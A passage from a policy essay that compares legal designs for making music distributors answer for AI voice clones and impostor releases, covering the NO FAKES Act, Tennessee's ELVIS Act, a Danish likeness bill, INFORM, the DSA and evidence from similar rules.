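That drives out a few more honest uploaders, but the impostors stay because they expect to make far more than the fee. Hamdani calls this unravelling, and it happens only if the distributor can't tell the two groups apart. A cheap check on names would let it refuse the ten impostors and leave the fee almost unchanged.

His earlier article on internet providers, *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), points out that a provider receives only a small part of the value of what its users do. DistroKid gets the same subscription fee from a musician who lives off her album as from one whose album nobody plays, so a rule that makes it pay for mistakes will lead it to drop either one as soon as it has doubts. The removals of October 2026 seem to fit this pattern, although DistroKid attributes them to Universal's claims.

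### Five laws and whom they cover

Lawmakers have already enacted or proposed several of these designs, mostly without music distributors in mind.

| Law | Nearest design | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover a music distributor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (United States) | Stay-down for upload platforms, liability after knowledge for distributors | A bill, through committee but stalled in the Senate | Yes |
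| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Liability after knowledge | In force since July 2024 | Yes, if it knows that nobody authorised the voice |
| Danish likeness bill | Notice and takedown | Introduced in October 2026, subject to parliament's approval | Probably, as a host, for fakes available in Denmark |
| INFORM Consumers Act (United States) | Mandatory verification | In force since June 2023 | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 (European Union) | Mandatory verification | In force for all marketplaces it covers since February 2024 | Generally no |

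Both verification laws were written for online shopping. INFORM requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of high-volume sellers (at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over twelve months). Sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue on the marketplace must also disclose a name and address to buyers. The law covers physical consumer goods offered by outside sellers, so it doesn't apply to songs, and distributors don't sell to listeners anyway. It probably doesn't cover most self-published books on Amazon either, because Amazon itself normally sells the copies.

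Article 30 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online marketplaces for goods or services to collect certain information from traders before letting them sell to consumers. A marketplace must obtain their contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details, any trade registration and a promise to offer only lawful products. It must also make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable and complete. The rule might apply to a shop such as Bandcamp, where fans buy music from the artists, if the artists count as traders. It would not apply to a distributor, because the distributor's customers have no contract with listeners. Small companies are also exempt.

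Extending INFORM to royalties would be simple in theory. Its $5,000 threshold would have required Smith to prove his identity on his second day of earning at the rate he forecast in 2017, but Portman's impostor would have fallen far short of it.

None of the five laws makes protection from lawsuits depend on identity checks. The closest American proposal is the SHOP SAFE Act, which members of Congress have introduced more than once since 2020 without passing it. It would make marketplaces liable for certain dangerous counterfeit goods unless they had taken listed precautions, including verifying the seller. It doesn't cover music, but a law for distributors could use the same structure.

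Tennessee's ELVIS Act applies to distributors only once they know a voice is unauthorised, and it sets no formal complaint procedure or deadline. It allows damages for actual losses and the wrongdoer's profits but sets no fixed minimum, so a singer in Portman's position would again have about $60 at stake. A label can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

Denmark's proposal would work through existing European rules on complaints. The culture minister proposed a ban on sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance without consent, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced on October 8. Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), an article sponsored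 by the law firm Zacco, describes the bill as a copyright-based tool that individuals could use to seek takedowns under the DSA.

That link to the DSA is useful to musicians because the DSA relies on other European or national law to define illegal content. Under the Danish law, a cloned voice would be illegal in Denmark even if the song infringed no copyright, and a distributor that ignored a proper complaint would lose its protection from liability there. A singer outside Denmark could presumably have the track blocked only for listeners in Denmark.

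### What the NO FAKES Act would require

The most detailed proposal is the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would give everyone a property right over realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice or appearance. Unlike the older American laws, it clearly addresses distributors. Those who can be liable include a "third party commercial supplier of sound recordings to a digital music provider", a description that fits DistroKid.

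The bill treats the companies in the royalty chain differently.

| Company | What makes it liable | Must it block new copies? | Fixed damages per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distributor | Knowing about the fake, or deliberately avoiding finding out, and not removing it as soon as feasible | No | $25,000 |
| An upload platform such as YouTube | Failing to act on a valid notice | Yes, if the digital fingerprint matches | $25,000 if it has made a good-faith effort to comply, otherwise up to $750,000 |
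| A streaming service, for music that distributors send it | Probably the same as a distributor | Probably not | Probably $25,000 |

(Victims can instead claim their actual losses plus the profits, if these come to more.)

The last row is uncertain because the bill's rules for streaming services apply to "user uploaded material", which covers material placed on a service at the direction of a consumer. It is unclear whether a musician who tells DistroKid to put a song on Spotify counts as a consumer. If not, the duty to keep copies down would not apply to distributors and streaming services, which handle most fake songs.

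Portman would have a strong case over *Orca* under the bill if her distributor ignored her complaint. At $25,000 per work, a court that counted each track separately could award her $250,000. If the distributor removed the album promptly, it would owe her nothing, but she could sue the uploader for $5,000 per work if she ever learned who it was.

The bill covers voices and appearances but not names, which excludes the easiest kind of impersonation. "Riding High", the AI song on Lathe of Heaven's page, sounded nothing like the band, so its singer would have no claim. The bill also wouldn't cover Portman's second fake album, which was instrumental, or the saxophone tunes under Sonny Criss's name. A podcaster whose voice was used in a fake advertisement would have a claim, but Jane Friedman would have none over books that someone else wrote under her name.

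Dead singers would fare better, since the right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for up to 70 years in total if the voice is still in public use, which includes keeping a recording on sale. Blaze Foley died in 1989, so whoever holds his rights could register them, but only within 90 days of the law taking effect.

The stay-down duty is also narrower than it sounds. The bill defines a digital fingerprint as an identifier so specific that it is "effectively certain" not to match anything else. One example it gives is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if even one bit of the file changes. A platform that chose this method would block an identical upload but miss the same song played 1% faster. It could choose a more flexible method, but only if that method almost never matched the wrong song. Given the false matches that independent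 musicians reported in October, this limit seems reasonable.

Under the bill, voluntarily using a removal tool would not by itself count as knowledge, so a distributor that screens uploads would face less legal risk than it does under the DMCA. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, which would settle the appeals courts' disagreement in the victim's favour for digital replicas.

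The bill lets a victim obtain a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's approval, to identify whoever posted a fake. But only "online services" have to answer these subpoenas, and a distributor is normally not one, which looks like an oversight. Portman could perhaps have learned the distributor's name from a streaming service, but the distributor could have withheld the uploader's name until she sued. A distributor might be able to register as an online service under one of the bill's broader categories. It would then have to answer subpoenas and close the accounts of repeat violators. In return, it would be liable only after receiving a formal notice. It is hard to guess whether many distributors would choose this.

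The bill does not require identity checks, and it expressly imposes no general duty to monitor. If it passed, DistroKid could leave its upload form unchanged and still comply, as long as it answered complaints quickly.

### Who supports it

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). American record labels reaffirmed their strong support for the bill (RIAA, *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Among artists' groups, the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also supports it (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) lists Hollywood and major technology firms as supporters too.

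The technology companies' support is understandable. YouTube, which backed the 2025 version, already runs Content ID, so a fingerprinting duty would add little to its costs but more to a new competitor's.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it "another layer of internet censorship" and argues that it fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected and raised free-speech concerns too. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether satire, or the AI images that President Trump shares, could break the law.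 Senator Chris Coons, who introduced the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The bill exempts satire, parody, news and commentary, so the EFF's worry is better understood as one about how platforms respond to complaints. Distributors employ no one to decide whether a song is satire or parody. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

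Independent distributors have said more in public about fines and voluntary checks than about these legal designs. DistroKid's head, Kaplan, has objected to penalties for fake plays that a distributor can't predict. That objection applies fully to strict liability but hardly at all to a duty to confirm an artist's name, which a distributor can do before the release. Symphonic and other distributors that already check identities would gain something from a law that required their competitors to do the same.

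### What has happened under similar rules

Seller verification has not been well tested. INFORM has been in force for more than three years, but no published study seems to have compared fraud before and after it. The first federal case ended in September 2025, when the shopping platform Temu agreed to pay $2 million. The government alleged that Temu lacked ways to report suspicious sellers and left out information about them, so the case is little evidence of whether the identity checks work.

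Better evidence comes from an experiment on companies that set up other companies. International standards call for these firms to identify their customers, as banks do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even when the email also mentioned the penalties. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries, probably because governments had put them under more pressure.

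This suggests that neither an unenforced verification duty nor the industry's voluntary pledge may work. A regulator could enforce a verification duty cheaply by uploading fake releases under willing artists' names and seeing which distributors ask for proof, as Maiberg did with a single song.

Checks on customers can become expensive, as they have for banks. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion a year of roughly $3 trillion in criminal money, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. These figures are rough and exclude crimes that never happened because the money would have been too hard to move. A distributor would need to do only a small part of what banks do, because it has to check who a customer is and whether the artist's name is theirs, but doesn't have to monitor every transaction continuously.

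Britain has tried something near strict liability. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays half, and the bank that held the fraudster's account pays the other half. That second bank's position is much like that of a distributor that accepted an impostor. In the first half of 2025, according to the trade body UK Finance, the number of such cases fell by about 8% but the money lost rose by about 12%, to £257.5 million. Victims are clearly better off, since most get their money back. Half a year of data is too little to show whether banks have become better at refusing fraudsters, but this kind of fraud has not fallen dramatically.

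Germany's sales tax rule for online marketplaces had more encouraging results, and it resembles the conditional safe harbour. In 2019 Germany made marketplaces liable for tax that their sellers failed to pay, unless the marketplace held a certificate showing that the seller had registered with the tax office. Chinese sellers had mostly ignored the tax. According to press reports at the time, their registrations rose from a few hundred to many thousands.

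The German rule relied on a document that proved exactly the fact the law required, but no public office certifies who may release music as Lathe of Heaven. The closest equivalent is Spotify's artist key, a code that an artist gives to trusted distributors. A law could protect any distributor that delivered a release with a valid key, but most artists don't have one yet, and it works only on Spotify.

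Notice and takedown has the longest record, and its errors are well documented. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of more than 1,800 copyright requests from a set of 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material clearly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own, which would be about 4.5 million mistakes in the full set. They found reasons to doubt the validity of 28.4%, for example because the sender hadn't considered fair use.

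Companies don't always catch such mistakes. In 2004 Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, put a text from 1871 on web pages at ten internet providers. She then used a free email account to complain about it, posing as the copyright owner's lawyer. Seven providers removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. The sample was tiny, and large platforms have become more sophisticated since, but a distributor that charges $24.99 a year may resemble those providers more than Google.

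YouTube's Content ID appears to have a much lower error rate, but it still made more than 2 million wrong claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about half of one percent of its roughly 722 million claims and won 60% of those disputes. The true number of wrong claims is probably higher, because many people give up or never notice. Josh Sahunta might not have noticed either if a friend hadn't asked about his album.

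### Which objections each design can answer

The risk of wrongful removal is greatest under strict liability, where the distributor pays for every fake it keeps but loses only $24.99 a year for each innocent customer it drops. A notice rule has the same weakness once a complaint arrives. NO FAKES tries to reduce this risk by penalizing false complaints. Anyone who knowingly sends one owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the material is a replica, or whether an exemption applies, counts as knowing. This is much stricter than the DMCA, which in California protects a complainant whose belief was honest but unreasonable. The penalty would not have helped Sahunta, because his album was removed over copyright.

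Uploaders could also contest a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an analysis by an American law firm, calls this the bill's most significant change, because earlier drafts gave them no formal way to object. The uploader would need a notarised signature and have to swear to the facts under penalty of perjury. The platform could then restore the song after at least 14 days, but wouldn't have to, whereas under the DMCA a host must restore material to keep its protection.

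The committee added a further limit on liability, for resemblances that are "purely coincidental". ArcaMax reports that the committee adopted the amendment without objection. The limit applies only where the person is not publicly known or the voice has no commercial value. It sensibly protects a musician whose AI singer happens to sound like a stranger in another state, but an unknown singer whose voice is cloned may face an argument over whether anyone meant to copy it.

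Mandatory verification and the conditional safe harbour would lead to fewer wrongful removals, because a distributor that has done its checks gains nothing by deleting music it isn't sure about. But both rules would cost small distributors more relative to their size. If an automated identity check costs $1.50 and every distributor also needs a compliance employee at $80,000 a year, a distributor that runs fewer checks pays more for each one.

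| | 10,000 customers | 4 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription income at $24.99 | about $250,000 | about $100 million |
| Identity checks | $15,000 (6%) | $6 million (6%) |
| Compliance employee | $80,000 (32%) | $80,000 (0.08%) |

DistroKid would presumably need more than one such employee, but hiring a hundred would cost only 8% of its income. The law could exempt small distributors, as the DSA exempts small marketplaces, but fraudsters could then use those distributors. It might be better for distributors to split the cost of a shared service that verifies each musician once for all of them. iDenfy already checks customers for several distributors.

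The designs deal least well with the objection about anonymity. American courts have long protected anonymous speech, including in a 1995 Supreme Court decision that struck down Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. INFORM's public disclosure of names and addresses would be a bad model for musicians who perform under a pseudonym. NO FAKES creates a similar problem, since a parodist who contests a removal must give an address that goes to the person who complained. A duty to check identity only before paying out royalties would let musicians publish anonymously as long as they didn't collect the money, but the check would come too late for someone like Portman.

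Lawmakers could therefore require uploaders to prove that an artist name is theirs before release, and to prove their identity before payment. A method like RouteNote's provides the first proof without revealing anyone's legal identity. To release music, an anonymous producer would need only to show control of the accounts under their stage name.

If one country places a duty on distributors alone, a fraudster refused there can sign up with a distributor in a country without that duty, as spammers moved to other banks. But the new distributor still has to deliver the song to Spotify, Apple Music or another large service, and those services can't easily move away from American or European law. If the law allowed them to accept music only from distributors that verify their customers, foreign distributors would have to verify theirs to stay in business. TikTok already seems to require this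 by contract. The drawback is that three or four streaming services would then decide which distributors' checks are good enough, and they would have even less reason than a distributor to listen to one musician's complaint.
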